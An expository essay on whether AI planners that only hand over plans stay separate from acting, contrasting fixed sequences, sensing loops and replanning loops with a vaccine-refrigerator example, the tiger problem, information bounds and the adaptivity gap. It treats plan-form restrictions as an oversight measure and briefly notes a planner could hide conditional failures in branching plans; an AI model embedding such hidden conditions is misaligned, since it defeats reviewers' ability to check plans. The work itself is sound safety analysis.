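# AI-generated plans with branches, loops and calls back to the planner: when a plan becomes a controller, and whether its form can be restricted

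## Plans, policies and feedback

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a plan is a description, made in advance, of what to do to reach a goal. A planner produces the plan and an executor carries it out. In *Planning Algorithms*, LaValle (2006) allows the planner to be a human who designs a robot's behaviour by hand, and the executor to be a human who receives an investment strategy from an algorithm. The planners of interest in AI safety are AI systems, and their executors may be programs, robots, people or organisations.

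The simplest plan is a list of actions to perform in order. A plan can also give the action as a function of the situation, which LaValle suggests for cases where nobody can predict the situation. The difference matters for safety proposals in which an AI system writes plans but never acts. If a plan contains responses to future events, it is hard to separate planning from acting.

### Why have an AI plan and not act

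Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for such a system in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation working on safe AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. His model is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver to use it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky calls this a tool, as opposed to an agent, and describes each as a program with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. Programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the two steps, which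 Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software. He saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, since neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything. Some people worried that good plans require an AI to go out and collect data, and he replied that a tool takes D as fixed but can recommend collecting more.

Drexler came to a similar view by thinking about how engineers build and use software. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services, in which agency is optional. A design service, for instance, generates candidate designs, simulates and scores them, and passes on the good ones for screening and possible use. Drexler expected AI to take direct control of fast tactical work like missile guidance and financial trading. For strategy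 he expected people to keep the decision, because a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. Nor did he think this would make them slow. His example is US nuclear strategy, which people have planned and revised over decades and which nonetheless provides for swift and overwhelming counterstrikes. (He later took the services idea further in what he calls the open agency model.)

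The nuclear example is reassuring about speed, but it also shows how much a plan can react to events after deliberation has ended. Karnofsky's two steps allow such plans too, since they put no limit on what A may be. Google Maps displays a list of turns, but another tool might display a program that monitors instruments and responds to them for a year, and that tool would still only have reported its result. Drexler conceded that the line between an agent and an oracle (a system that only answers questions) can blur, because an oracle affects the world through its clients' actions.

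The distinction tends to blur further in practice. A systems administrator, commenting on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described the usual course of automation, in which people first write a program that answers a question and then, once it answers reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors, and still got surprises.

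### How observations enter a plan

Control engineers classify systems by whether the results of earlier actions influence later ones. In open-loop control they do not, so an open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions settled before it starts. A closed-loop controller chooses later actions based on the results of earlier ones. According to *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026), it typically uses the difference between a reference value and the observed condition, called the error, to generate a corrective command.

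Expecting feedback later can change which first step is best. In an example from *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage of a short route. "Enter, then left" and "enter, then right" each risk meeting the obstacle, so a planner restricted to fixed sequences may choose a long detour instead. If the traveller can look after entering and then choose a passage, the short route becomes attractive.

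*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a numerical example of the same kind of problem, with two moves, each up or down. Going down first earns 20 regardless of the second move. Going up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one, a second move up earns 30 and a move down earns nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. The sequence up-up therefore earns 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 on average, as does up-down, so the most any fixed sequence can earn is 20. A plan that goes up first and then chooses the second move according to the place reached earns 30 every time.

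A policy, the general form of such a plan, is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a policy π as a map from each history h to a probability distribution over actions. Here h is everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward so far, and π(a | h) is the probability of taking action a after history h. A rule that always picks a single action is the special case in which that action has probability 1. The definition uses the whole history because the agent cannot see the full state of the world. For example, a single reading of 7 °C does not show whether a refrigerator is cooling or warming, and the two cases call for different actions. Usage varies between fields, and some papers use "policy" to mean nearly the opposite, a distribution over fixed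 action sequences.

People seldom write out a response to every possible history. What they write more often is a conditional plan, which names in advance which actions follow which observations. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* builds these up from nothing:

- The empty plan is a conditional plan.
- An ordinary action followed by a conditional plan is a conditional plan.
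- A sensing action followed by a set of mutually exclusive cases, each with its own conditional plan, is a conditional plan.

The executor performs the sensing action, finds the one case that holds and continues with the plan attached to that case. A branch point is any place in the plan where an observation determines what comes next. A fixed sequence is a conditional plan with no branch points, and a branching plan can be proved equivalent to a policy.

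A primitive is an action that the plan treats as a single step, whatever goes on inside it. LaValle describes how a planner can package one plan as an action within a larger plan, like a subroutine, and nest plans this way to any depth. A planner call is a step at which the executor calls the planner or another model to decide what to do next.

Planner calls allow a different kind of feedback than branch points do. In a sensing loop, the plan handles the feedback and its logic stays as the planner wrote it, whereas a replanning loop returns the feedback to the planner, which then changes the plan. *AdaPlanner* (2023), a paper on planning with language models, similarly distinguishes systems that keep the initial plan and adjust one action at a time from systems that revise all the remaining actions.

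### Five plans for a cold store

Suppose that a pharmacy asks an AI planner to look after a refrigerator full of vaccines overnight, from 20:00 to 06:00. Under the guidance in the CDC's *Vaccine Storage Units*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the temperature must stay between 2 and 8 °C at all times. Exposure outside the recommended range can make vaccines less potent, as the Public Health Agency of Canada's *National Vaccine Storage and Handling Guidelines* (2026) warn. The planner might hand over any of these:

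- Plan A: Run the compressor for the first 15 minutes of every hour.
- Plan B: Follow plan A until 02:00, then read the thermometer once. Above 6 °C, run the compressor for 25 minutes of each remaining hour; below 4 °C, for 5 minutes; otherwise continue as before.
- Plan C: Read the thermometer every minute. Above 6 °C, switch the compressor on; below 4 °C, switch it off; otherwise leave it alone.
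- Plan D: Follow plan C, but if anything unexpected happens, ask the planner what to do, and do it.
- Plan E: Install a thermostat and switch it on.

If somebody fetches a dose at 00:30 and leaves the door ajar, the compressor still runs the same ten spells of 15 minutes, because Plan A is a fixed sequence. That may be enough on a quiet night, and a pharmacist can read the whole night's activity in the plan beforehand.

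Plan B has one branch point, which depends on the reading at 02:00. The open door affects that reading, so the compressor then runs for longer, but this is an hour and a half after the door opened. If the door had opened at 02:05, plan B would have done no better than plan A. With plan B, the pharmacist has three possible nights to review instead of one.

Under plan C the compressor comes on within a minute of the temperature passing 6 °C. The pharmacist can no longer review the possible nights one by one. The executor takes 600 readings, and the compressor may be on or off after each, which gives 2⁶⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, though the physics of refrigerators rules out nearly all of them. The rule is still short and easy to follow, and arguably easier to judge than plan A's timetable, whose merits depend on a forecast. It is a sensing loop, and deleting the planner at 20:01 would not affect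 it. Its weakness is that it covers only what its author thought of. If the compressor breaks down, the executor will keep trying to switch it on until morning.

Plan D handles the dead compressor by calling the planner. LaValle generally assumes instead that the machine has no further contact with the planner once it has the plan, reasoning that a plan should already account for new information during execution. Under plan D, the planner can choose actions at three in the morning that nobody reviewed the evening before. How often it can do so depends on what counts as "unexpected", which the plan doesn't define.

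Pharmacies already have a procedure that resembles plan D but is much more tightly specified, because its trigger is a number and the people to ask are on a contact list. Under the CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026), staff respond to any reading outside the manufacturer's range by notifying the vaccine coordinator or a supervisor, labelling the exposed vaccines "do not use", recording the details, and contacting the immunisation programme or the manufacturer for guidance.

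Plan E is the shortest and least informative. It is a fixed sequence of two actions without a branch point, so by form it belongs with plan A. But according to the archived Canadian guidance *General Requirements*, a refrigerator thermostat detects temperature changes and switches the compressor on and off accordingly, so the store behaves much as it would under plan C. All the feedback is inside a primitive, and it continues after 06:00 because nothing in plan E ends it.

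The pharmacist cannot even tell from plan E what temperature to expect. The CDC advises setting a refrigerator's thermostat at the factory setting or the midpoint, for example 5 °C, but warns that the dials generally show levels of coldness, not temperatures, so the temperature has to be measured. LaValle allows for plans like this one, noting that a planner's output is sometimes best understood as the design of an entire machine.

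At the moment of handover, all five plans are what Karnofsky's tool would produce: the planner has calculated something and reported it. By three in the morning, they differ in what the compressor is following, which may be a timetable, a reading from an hour ago, a reading from the last minute, a fresh instruction from the planner, or a device that the plan mentions in one word. Plans A and E, which look most alike on paper, differ most in how they behave when the door is open. Which of the five still keep planning separate from acting? Can a rule about the form of a plan admit some of them and exclude the rest?

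## When a written plan becomes a policy

A test for deciding which of these plans to allow has to compare what the executor would do on different nights. It can't depend on wording, because a plan can contain the word "if" and still amount to a timetable.

### A test for fixed sequences

*Conditional planning*, a chapter of university lecture notes, treats a plan as a mapping from the observations made so far to the next action. Call the plan π. Its first action comes before any observation. Its second, π(o₁), may depend on the first observation o₁, its third, π(o₁, o₂), on the first two, and so on. The plan is a fixed sequence exactly when

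π(h) = π(h′) for every two histories h and h′ of the same length.

If even one pair of equally long histories gets different actions, the plan uses feedback. (The histories that Li and colleagues use to define a policy also contain past actions and rewards. Leaving these out costs nothing here. For a plan that always picks a single action, the past actions follow from the observations, and any reward the executor can see counts as an observation.)

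Suppose the thermometer in the cold store logs a reading every minute, whether or not anyone uses it. Plan A passes the test because it switches the compressor on and off according to elapsed time alone, so the compressor runs at the same times on a warm night as on a cold one. Plan B fails because it depends on one reading. At 02:20 the compressor is running if the thermometer showed 7 °C at 02:00, and idle if it showed 5 °C.

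Plan C fails almost everywhere and shows why the test compares whole histories and not just the latest readings. At 5 °C the executor leaves the compressor as it is, so the compressor is running if the store was recently too warm and idle if it was recently too cold. Two nights can therefore have the same midnight reading but different compressor settings.

The presence or absence of the word "if" doesn't show whether a plan passes the test. "If the door is open, wait ten minutes; otherwise wait ten minutes" passes, because both branches lead to the same action. "Run the compressor until the thermometer shows 5 °C" has no "if" but fails, because the length of the run depends on the readings.

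### Unrolling a plan into a tree

Plan B can be drawn as a tree. A single trunk runs from 20:00 to 02:00, then splits into three branches, one for each temperature range, which run to 06:00. Every history follows the trunk and, after 02:00, the branch that matches the 02:00 reading. It therefore leads to one place in the tree and so to one action, which makes the tree a policy. The policy is finite-horizon, meaning that it covers a limited number of steps.

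We can also convert any finite-horizon policy into a conditional plan, provided that the number of possible observations is finite. We write the policy's first action at the root, draw a branch for each possible observation, write the policy's next action on each branch, and repeat until the last step. The resulting plan may be very large. Meuleau and Smith (2003), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, rely on this equivalence when they look for the best plan with at most k branch points, which is the best fixed sequence when k = 0 and the best policy when k has no limit.

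Programs have loops and variables as well as branches, so it is less obvious that they unroll. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog*, prove that they do, using a language for programming robots. Their construction goes through the program one step at a time:

- If the program has finished, stop.
- If the next step is an ordinary action, write it down and continue.
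- If the next step is a sensing action, write it down, followed by an "if" with one side for each result. Then build each side as though the sensor had returned that result.

The finished tree produces the same executions as the program. The proof requires a known bound on the number of steps and a program that always specifies the executor's next action. It covers sensors with two possible readings and extends to any finite number of readings.

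A companion theorem shows that a program with no sensing actions is equivalent to a fixed sequence, because the construction never reaches the third case and the tree therefore has no branches. So loops, variables and "if" statements add no feedback by themselves, which is useful to know when drafting a rule. For example, a program that runs a compressor in a loop of ten identical hours is a shorter way of writing plan A.

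Plan C is bounded because it ends at 06:00, after 600 readings. Each reading falls into one of three cases, so the unrolled tree has 3⁶⁰⁰ endings, or about 10²⁸⁶. No computer could store that tree, and plan C's three lines are equivalent to it only in what they make the compressor do. Some programs have no bound. *Conditional planning* gives a five-line example in which two lines can send the executor back to line 1, with no limit in the plan on how often this happens. Its tree is infinite, but cutting it off after any chosen number of steps leaves a finite-horizon policy for those steps.

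### Counting fixed sequences and policies

Even a small case has many more policies than fixed sequences. If an executor takes three steps, with two possible actions at each step and one of two possible observations after it, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 fixed sequences. A policy has to supply an action for each possible history of observations. There is one history before the first step, two before the second and four before the third. The observation after the third step doesn't count because no action follows it. With two choices for each of the seven histories, there are 2⁷ = 128 policies.

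Of the 128 policies, 8 are fixed sequences and 120 use feedback. Of those 120, 32 have exactly one branch point. Among these, 24 branch on the first observation, and 8 ignore the first and branch on the second. A rule allowing at most one branch point would admit 40 of the 128 policies, including the 8 fixed sequences.

With a actions, b possible observations and T steps, there are aᵀ fixed sequences, while the number of policies is a raised to the power 1 + b + b² + … + bᵀ⁻¹. This exponent grows exponentially with T. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are 1,024 fixed sequences and 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. A patient reviewer could read all of the 1,024 sequences. Restricting a planner to fixed sequences removes nearly all the ways it could respond to trouble, and nearly all the ways it could arrange for something to go wrong only under particular conditions.

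### Strategies and robot programs

Game theorists called such a policy a strategy before AI planning existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a player's pure strategy as one that specifies a choice for each time the player has to choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* traces game theory to von Neumann's work of 1928 and 1940–41.

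In an introduction to von Neumann's theory, the mathematician Bohnenblust explained a strategy as a set of instructions to a double or a machine. The instructions must cover everything that chance and the opponents might do, so the player need not be present during the game. Bohnenblust imagined a friend collecting all of a player's strategies in a huge book, one to a page. The player points to a page, and a deputy plays the game by following it. For the small case above, the book would have 128 pages, 8 of them with fixed sequences.

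Bohnenblust wanted to reduce the player's part in the game to a single deliberate move, the choice of a page. An AI planner that hands over a complete conditional plan also makes one choice, and every later action follows from that choice and from events. This supports the idea of a planner that never acts, since there is only one moment to supervise. But that one choice can settle an enormous number of actions, and Bohnenblust noted that even simple social games have a great many strategies.

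Players can also choose a strategy at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The random choice adds no feedback. If the pharmacy tossed a coin at 20:00 to choose between two timetables, the compressor would still follow the chosen timetable whether or not anyone opened the door.

Planning researchers reached a similar definition while working on robots. By the mid-1990s, some programs could generate conditional plans, but no one had given a clear general account of what those programs should produce. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, proposed that a plan is a program in a simple robot language that includes sensing actions. The planner must find a program that the robot would know at the outset will achieve the goal, even if the robot does not yet know which actions it will take.

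De Giacomo and colleagues see a danger in accepting any program as a plan. If the language is general enough, working out how to execute the program may be as hard as achieving the original goal. They therefore require that an executor be able to follow a plan without deliberation. At every stage, it must know the next step from what it knew at the start and what its sensors have shown since.

The instruction "if the vaccines are still potent, keep them; otherwise discard them" breaks this requirement when nobody in the pharmacy can test potency. Because potency is not observed, no history of observations determines which action to take, and the executor has to guess or ask somebody. A plan with many such conditions leaves much of the planning to the executor. The simplest protection is to let a plan branch only on something just sensed. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that any such plan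 that is sure to run to completion also meets their requirement.

### Does code erase the line between planning and acting?

If a plan is a program and a program is a policy, planning may seem no different from acting. A planner that hands over plan C would then, in effect, have arranged to run the refrigerator all night.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) support this view in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They classified behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs, not by how the object works inside. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and admitted that this definition was vague. They made it more precise by adding negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock, though designed for a purpose, is not,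 because its movement is not directed towards any particular final condition.

Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. The device had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The shell could not correct its course in flight, so all the information about the target had to be used before firing. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the similar case of a snake striking at a frog. The strike is over before nerve impulses can travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles to adjust it. They nevertheless held that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, and the snake presumably gets its signals before it strikes.

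Plan A is like the snake's strike or the clock, depending on whether one counts the forecast that went into it. Plan C is much closer to the torpedo, because the gap between the actual temperature and the permitted range drives the compressor. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe voluntary human action similarly. A person lifting a glass of water chooses the purpose without commanding particular muscles to contract in a particular order. In the same way, a planner that writes plan C sets a temperature range without scheduling when the compressor switches on and off. By the 1943 standard, purposeful behaviour therefore continues in the cold store until morning, even though the planner finished the evening before.

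A plan that uses feedback can also fail by overcorrecting, which plan A cannot do. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, then corrects so strongly that it overshoots further the other way, until it misses altogether. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to the mouth. Anyone reviewing a plan that makes corrections has to ask whether those corrections could produce growing errors like these.

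I think the argument from feedback proves less than it seems to, because of the method behind it.

An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell whether somebody wrote a response in advance or a planner is working it out now. The 1943 classification puts plans C and D in the same class on a night when they produce the same switching.

The objection to the claim is that the executor never reconsiders what to do. It reacts up to 600 times in a night, but the logic of plan C is fixed once the planner has written it. If the compressor broke down, reconsidering would mean detecting that the switch has no effect and looking for another action, such as moving the vaccines to another refrigerator. The planner could have written that response into the plan, but the executor would then still be following a rule rather than looking for a response itself.

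In *Selection vs Control*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski gives terms for this difference, dividing what people call optimisation into two clusters. In selection, a process constructs a candidate, evaluates it, tries others, and then outputs one. Trying a candidate takes only the effort of checking it. In control, a process gets only one path through the world, like a heat-seeking missile in flight, and every decision along the way counts. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates selection with a device that could teleport its owner to any point in space and back, so the owner could find a target by trying places out.

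A thermostat controls without selecting. A guided missile probably does too, since Demski expects it to use explicit formulae rather than a search. A chess program does both, since it has to play each game well from start to finish and considers many moves before making each one. Demski notes that people often use a search to design a controller, and that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

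An AI planner that writes plan C uses selection to produce a controller. It compares possible rules before 20:00 and hands one over, and after that there is only control. Under plan D, selection can start again at any hour, even when the vaccines are already warming. Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing therefore holds in plan C, even though that plan reacts to events all night, but it does not hold in plan D.

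The distinction is not sharp, and Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about it. A chess program is also frozen code, yet it searches for moves that its programmers never considered. A plan written as a program could contain a search too. IndiGolog has a search operator that lets the executor take a step only after establishing that the step can lead to completion. A large enough table of branches could copy a planner's behaviour without any search. Demski also doubts that the danger begins with search, because a controller without one might still optimise powerfully for something its designers did not want. A reviewer who knows that a plan's logic is frozen can therefore be sure that nobody will rewrite it while it runs, but not that it is simple or harmless.

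One commenter on Demski's post prefers to distinguish searching inside a system from steering the world outside it, and this version of the distinction may be more useful for plans. Plan C steers without searching, and a planner whose plan is never carried out has only searched.

### Three grades of feedback

The formal test separates plan A from the rest but cannot separate plan C from plan D, because plan D and its planner together also give an action for each history and so form a policy. Plan D differs in that the document the pharmacist receives contains only part of this policy. In Bohnenblust's book, plan D would be a page that tells the deputy to telephone the player. That page is not a strategy, because the player has to stay within reach.

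We therefore also need to ask whether the plan, as handed over, specifies the response to every observation that might occur. Together the two questions give three grades: no loop, sensing loop only, and replanning loop.

| Plan | Same action for all histories of equal length? | Every response settled at handover? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: timetable | Yes | Yes | No loop |
| B: one reading at 02:00 | No | Yes | Sensing loop only |
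| C: a reading every minute | No | Yes | Sensing loop only |
| D: plan C, but ask the planner about anything unexpected | No | No | Replanning loop |

Plan B is a loop only in a loose sense, because it uses feedback once. It has the same grade as plan C because grades depend on where responses come from, not how many there are. Someone who cares about the amount of feedback needs a further limit within the middle grade, such as a maximum number of branch points.

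De Giacomo and colleagues define operators that correspond to the upper two grades. With the first, the system deliberates once, finds a program that is sure to succeed whatever the sensors show, and commits to it. This is a sensing loop, and it can fail if something outside the system's control interferes. The second adds monitoring. The system stores the original task, the starting situation and the situation it expects next, and compares the expected situation with the actual one. If an outside event means the current program can no longer complete the original task, the system looks for another program that fits the actions already taken and still completes that task.

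This is a much more constrained replanning loop than plan D. The trigger is defined exactly, whereas plan D has only the word "unexpected", and the original task limits what the new plan may do. It is still a replanning loop because the replacement program did not exist when execution began, so nobody could have reviewed it beforehand.

Deleting the planner at 20:01 is a practical way to check the grade of any plan. Plans A, B and C would run unchanged, while plan D would stop at the first unexpected event because it could not call the planner. Researchers can also remove the planner in experiments to measure what each kind of loop contributes. The check does not reveal the feedback inside plan E's thermostat, since plan E also runs without the planner.

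## Calculating how much feedback a task needs

The task can be used to calculate how many branch points a plan should be allowed. V₀ is the average reward of the best plan with no branch points, V₁ is that of the best plan with at most one, and so on. The calculation can stop when another branch point adds too little reward to justify including it. These values never fall as the limit rises, since a plan can leave a permitted branch point unused, and they never exceed the average reward of the best policy. It helps to calculate the best policy's average reward early, because subtracting V₀ from it gives the most that feedback could add in the task, which is sometimes zero.

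Each branch point adds work, mostly because it has to be checked, which is one reason NASA wanted few of them in its Mars rover plans. This work has to be expressed in the same units as the reward, which takes judgement. The rest can be calculated from a model that gives the probability of each outcome and each reading.

### Rationing the looks

Meuleau and Smith find the best plan with at most k branch points by changing the task and solving the changed version with standard methods. They hide every reading from the executor, so the best it can do is follow a fixed sequence. They then add a special action, "observe and branch", which reveals one reading, takes no time and can be used only k times. Each use moves the executor into a copy of the task with one fewer use left.

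Because the executor is blind most of the time, the calculation has to track a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in. Let Vₖ(x, t) be the most that a plan can earn on average from belief x, with t steps and k looks left. It is the larger of two quantities:

- Act now: the best, over all actions a, of the expected reward of a plus Vₖ(x′, t − 1), where x′ is the belief after a.
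- Look now: the sum, over all readings o, of the probability of o times Vₖ₋₁(xₒ, t), where xₒ is the belief after reading o.

The second line uses the values with one fewer look, so the calculation starts with V₀ and works upwards. Within each level, it works backwards from the last step. Finding the best limited plan can still take a great deal of computation for large tasks. If a reading depends on the action just taken, Meuleau and Smith attach the branch to that action.

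Limiting the looks along each run is different from limiting the branch points in the whole plan. When every reading has two possible values, a limit of two looks per run allows three branch points in the whole plan, because both sides of the first branch point may branch again. A limit of ten per run allows 1,023. Meuleau and Smith also consider plans with a single main line and simple branches that do not branch again.

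### The tiger problem

One of their test cases is a version of a standard puzzle. An executor stands before two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a reward is behind the other. Opening the door with the reward adds 6 to the executor's score, and opening the tiger's door subtracts 10. Listening subtracts 1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After a door is opened, the tiger is placed at random again and the executor starts over.

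Suppose there are three steps. Opening a door without using any report earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 on average, which is worse than listening. The best fixed sequence is therefore to listen three times and ignore the reports, for a total of −3.

With one branch point, the executor can listen and then open the door away from the sound. Opening that door earns 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 10 = 3.6 on average. One step remains, with a new tiger and no branch points left, so the executor listens again. The total is −1 + 3.6 − 1 = 1.6.

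With two branch points along each run, it can listen twice before deciding. There are three cases:

- Both reports are right, with probability 0.85² = 0.7225. Opening the door they favour earns 6.
- Both reports are wrong, with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. Opening the door they favour costs 10.
- The reports disagree, with probability 0.255. The odds are even again, so the executor listens a third time and pays 1.

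The total is −2 + 4.335 − 0.225 − 0.255 = 1.855. No policy does better over three steps, because there is no action after the third step that another reading could change.

If the whole plan can have at most two branch points, only one side of the first can branch again. After the first report, that side is worth −1 + 4.335 − 0.225 − 0.255 = 2.855, and the other is worth 3.6 − 1 = 2.6. The whole plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.855 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.7275.

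| Branch points allowed | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −4 |
| One | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Two in the whole plan | 1.7275 | 2.9 |
| Two along each run | 1.855 | 5.2 |

Over three steps, the first branch point is worth 4.6, and a second along each run adds only 0.255. If the burden of checking the extra branches outweighs that gain, one branch point is better than two.

A fourth step changes the answer, because there is now time to listen, open, listen and open, which earns 2 × (−1 + 3.6) = 5.2. With a single branch point the executor can make only one informed opening, so a second look in each run is worth another 4.6. The second look is worth this much because it concerns a new tiger, about which the first report gives no information. The number of looks a task needs depends heavily on how often new uncertainty arises, and the length of the plan is a poor guide to that.

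The four-step column also shows that counting branch points over the whole plan can count the same check twice. Whichever door the executor opens first, it then faces the same situation and should make the same second check. A tree-shaped plan has to repeat that check on both sides of the first branch, so the plan worth 5.2 has three branch points. A limit of two for the whole plan would exclude it, although a reviewer has only two different checks to understand.

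The rule about when to stop can also mislead. Suppose listening is right only 55% of the time. Acting on one report earns 0.55 × 6 − 0.45 × 10 = −1.2, which is worse than listening again, so over three steps V₁ is −3, the same as V₀. Stopping there would wrongly suggest that feedback is useless. The first look does help when a second follows, because two reports that agree are more reliable than one. A plan with two looks along each run earns −2 + 0.3025 × 6 − 0.2025 × 10 − 0.495 = −2.705. Comparing V₀ with the ceiling would have revealed the mistake.

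### How much uncertainty a reading can remove

The calculation so far takes a complete model, including rewards. There is also a general limit on what sensing can achieve, which applies when the aim is to make the final state of a system more predictable. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, measure unpredictability by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible states. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a state known for certain has none. They prove that

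entropy removed with feedback ≤ the most that any blind action can remove + information sensed.

The information sensed is the mutual information between the starting state and the chosen action, which is how much learning the action reduces uncertainty about the starting state, on average. It is zero for a fixed sequence of actions.

Their example is a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip, like a lamp with a push button. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the goal is to have it off. If the executor doesn't look, 1 bit of uncertainty remains whether or not it presses the button, because pressing only swaps the two possibilities. An executor that looks first, and presses only if the lamp is on, removes all the uncertainty. It senses 1 bit and removes 1 bit, the most the bound allows. If its sensor is wrong 15% of the time, like the listening in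 the tiger problem, the lamp ends up off with probability 0.85. About 0.61 bits of uncertainty then remain, so the executor has removed only 0.39 bits.

If an off switch replaces the button, the executor can turn the lamp off without looking, because the switch sends both starting states to the same final state. Touchette and Lloyd first stated the bound in an earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, which traces the need for information in the flipping example to actions that only rearrange the states. An engineer who wants a plan with less feedback can therefore look for better actions as well as better plans.

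The proof groups the possible runs by the action chosen. Every run in a group gets the same action, so within each group the controller is in effect blind, though it faces a narrower range of starting states. No blind action can remove more than the blind maximum from any group, and the average narrowing equals the information sensed.

The blind maximum covers every possible starting distribution, including ones that the task never presents. *Proof Explained*, an online tutorial on the theorem, illustrates this with a guessing game. The state is a string of five binary digits, and the action is to name a string. A correct guess sets the state to 00000, while a wrong one replaces it with a random string other than 00000. Suppose that only two strings are possible, each with probability one half. An executor that can tell them apart senses 1 bit and ends with no uncertainty. A blind one guesses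 wrongly half the time and ends with 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 31, or about 3.5 bits. One bit of sensing therefore lowers the final uncertainty by about 3.5 bits from the same start. The theorem still holds, because the blind maximum is zero (reached when the string is known from the beginning) and the sensing executor removes 1 bit, which is within the limit of 0 + 1.

So the bound doesn't limit a one-bit sensor to improving on a blind plan by at most one bit in a particular task. It is also a poor measure of usefulness, because entropy doesn't depend on what anybody wants. A lamp has zero entropy whether it is certainly on or certainly off. If all the rewards in the tiger problem were a thousand times larger, each report would still carry 0.39 bits, but acting on it would be worth a thousand times as much.

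Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, point out that the bound covers a single action. When a controller acts repeatedly, successive readings tend to overlap, and only the new information in each reading can reduce entropy further. In the tiger problem, the first report gives 0.39 bits and a second report about the same tiger adds about 0.21, whereas a report about a new tiger adds the full 0.39. Cao and Feito also describe a controller that drives particles by switching a force field on and off. Even within this one system, the value of a bit depends on which output matters. The extra flow of particles that feedback can produce is at most proportional to the square root of the information per measurement, while the extra power is at most proportional to the information itself.

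The theorem is more informative for unstable systems, where errors grow by themselves. Touchette and Lloyd simulate a simple chaotic equation, xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ), with a controller that makes small adjustments to r according to the measured x. In one run they switched the feedback on at step 50, and x settled close to its target. When they switched it off at step 150, the erratic motion returned at once. At the setting used in that run, small errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so the controller must sense at least 0.59 bits per step on average to keep x within a given band. In simulations of about 10,000 runs, a sensor that rounded its readings came close to this theoretical limit, and one with random noise did noticeably worse. If a plan has to run indefinitely on a task like this, a fixed number of readings from a sensor of limited precision will not be enough.

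### The adaptivity gap

Researchers in stochastic optimisation, the study of decisions with random outcomes, ask how much a fixed sequence can lose across a class of tasks. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) proposes a measure called the adaptivity gap. Each task in the class has a ratio, which is the average value of the best policy divided by that of the best fixed sequence. The adaptivity gap is the largest of these ratios or, if there is no largest, the number that they approach.

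In their problem, a knapsack has a known capacity, and each item has a known value but a random size that becomes known only when somebody puts the item in. The first item that doesn't fit ends the packing and earns nothing. Dean and colleagues note that the same problem describes scheduling, with jobs as items and a deadline as the capacity. One of their examples, put in minutes, has an hour available and three jobs worth 1 each:

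- Job 1 takes 12 or 36 minutes, with equal probability.
- Job 2 takes 48 minutes.
- Job 3 takes 24 or 54 minutes, with equal probability.

The fixed order 1, 2, 3 always completes job 1, and completes job 2 if job 1 took 12 minutes, so it earns 1.5 on average. No other fixed order does better. A policy can start with job 1 and then check the clock. If 48 minutes remain, it does job 2, which just fits. If only 24 remain, it tries job 3, which fits half the time. This earns 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, so the ratio is 1.75/1.5 = 7/6.

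Dean and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds 4, so some fixed order always earns at least a quarter of what the best policy earns, and they give an efficient method for finding one. The true maximum may be much smaller. Their worst example has a ratio close to 1.25, and Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raise this to 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37. For some kinds of randomness, a fixed order loses nothing. If job lengths follow exponential distributions, for example, the best policy is to take the jobs in order of value per expected minute.

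Giving up as much as a factor of four may be worthwhile because the best policy, like plan C, can have an enormous tree. Dean and colleagues describe a case with two types of item in equal numbers, where the best policy chooses one type when the remaining capacity is odd and the other when it is even. For 20 items, the tree has at least 184,756 endings.

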